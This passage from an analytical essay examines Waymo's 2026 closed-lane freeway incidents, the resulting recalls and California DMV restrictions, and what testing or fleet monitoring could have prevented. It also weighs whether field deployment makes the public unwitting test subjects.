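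*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) and *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) describe the autumn events, based on the November filing. The update of 6 November was meant to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, but three cars entered a closed lane three days later.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard". According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), the DMV cited three cars that entered a closure near Burlingame and another that seemed to try to get around police holding back traffic. The Burlingame cars are probably the three from 9 November, although Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* dates that event to 5 November, before the update.

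*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the restriction applies to both commercial service and driverless testing. It will remain until Waymo shows that its corrections work. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five areas that had them, out of the 13 where it operates.

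The November recall covers 4,488 cars and has no final remedy. Nobody was hurt in the closed-lane events. For now, Waymo keeps the cars off freeways, which in effect shrinks their operational design domain (ODD). On the same day as this recall, Waymo filed another after a collision in which one of its cars was following a police officer's directions and something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had already completed the software update for that problem on 6 November.

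### What Waymo could have known, and when

Every developer of driverless cars knows about roadworks, but the particular arrangements of signs, cones and other traffic were unknown. The Phoenix closures were the easiest to anticipate because road authorities had planned them. Waymo could have compared its routes with published closures before each night's driving, or sent cars through such closures with a specialist at the wheel.

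The May failures were harder to foresee if they depended on a closed lane and another hazard occurring together. Engineers with a list of 40 freeway conditions would have 780 pairs to consider, including rain with a stalled lorry and low sun with a motorcycle. The pair involved in a failure looks obvious in hindsight. Combinatorial tests in simulation could have covered all 780 pairs without anyone guessing which one mattered, provided that the list included both conditions and the simulator reproduced them well.

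Monitoring could not have prevented the first entry, but it might have prevented some of the later ones that day. All the cars run similar software, so if one mishandles a closure, the next is likely to do the same. If the seven cars in May arrived one after another, an automatic rule that closed a stretch of road to the fleet after the first entry could have stopped most of them.

The autumn events are the hardest to excuse, because by then Waymo had known about closed lanes for months. In June, it could have written an indicator for the claim that its cars no longer entered closed lanes, with a pause in freeway service after two entries. Eleven entries followed over 40 days, and a pause after the second would probably have prevented most of them.

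Road workers need the car to stay out of closed lanes, whatever the layout. Every entry into a closed lane is evidence against the claim that it does, even if Waymo could argue, perhaps correctly in a narrow sense, that each layout was a new surprise.

Showing that such a fix has worked is also difficult. The 13 entries in April and May happened on three days within a 38-day period. If each of the three days counts as one independent event, then by the same calculation as for the automatic brake, it would take about another 38 days of similar driving without an entry to show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen at all. Waymo could have gathered some of this evidence with specialists at the wheel, as it is doing now during the pause.

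### Is the public part of the test?

Field monitoring works only if cars encounter unexpected situations on real roads, where other people may get hurt. Neither Herzberg nor the workers behind the cones in the Waymo case had agreed to take part in a test. Critics can fairly object that a company expecting to learn from failures after release is using these people as test subjects.

The usual reply, that no release can be free of unknown situations, is true, and a practicable amount of testing can rule out little. California requires makers of light vehicles to complete 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before they can apply to deploy (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). In 50,000 miles, a car has about a 5% chance of meeting a situation that occurs once in a million miles. Waiting also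 does harm if the cars are safer than human drivers overall, as Waymo's crash figures suggest, although the people who benefit are not always the ones exposed to a new hazard.

But the reply justifies only the first occurrence of a surprise. Suppose a hazardous situation occurs once in a million miles, and 4,000 cars each drive 100 miles a day. If the company takes 40 days to correct the problem after the first event, it should expect 16 more. It should expect 0.8 if it has only 200 cars on the road, or 0.4 if it keeps all 4,000 but takes them off the affected roads within a day. A company that releases new functions gradually and acts quickly therefore exposes the public to far fewer repeats.

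By this standard, Waymo has a reasonable defence for its first failures in Phoenix, because it reviewed them and restricted freeway driving, but a weak one for those in the autumn. Uber's defence is weak from the start, because it applies to situations that reasonable work before release would not have revealed. Accident statistics already included people crossing roads away from crossings.
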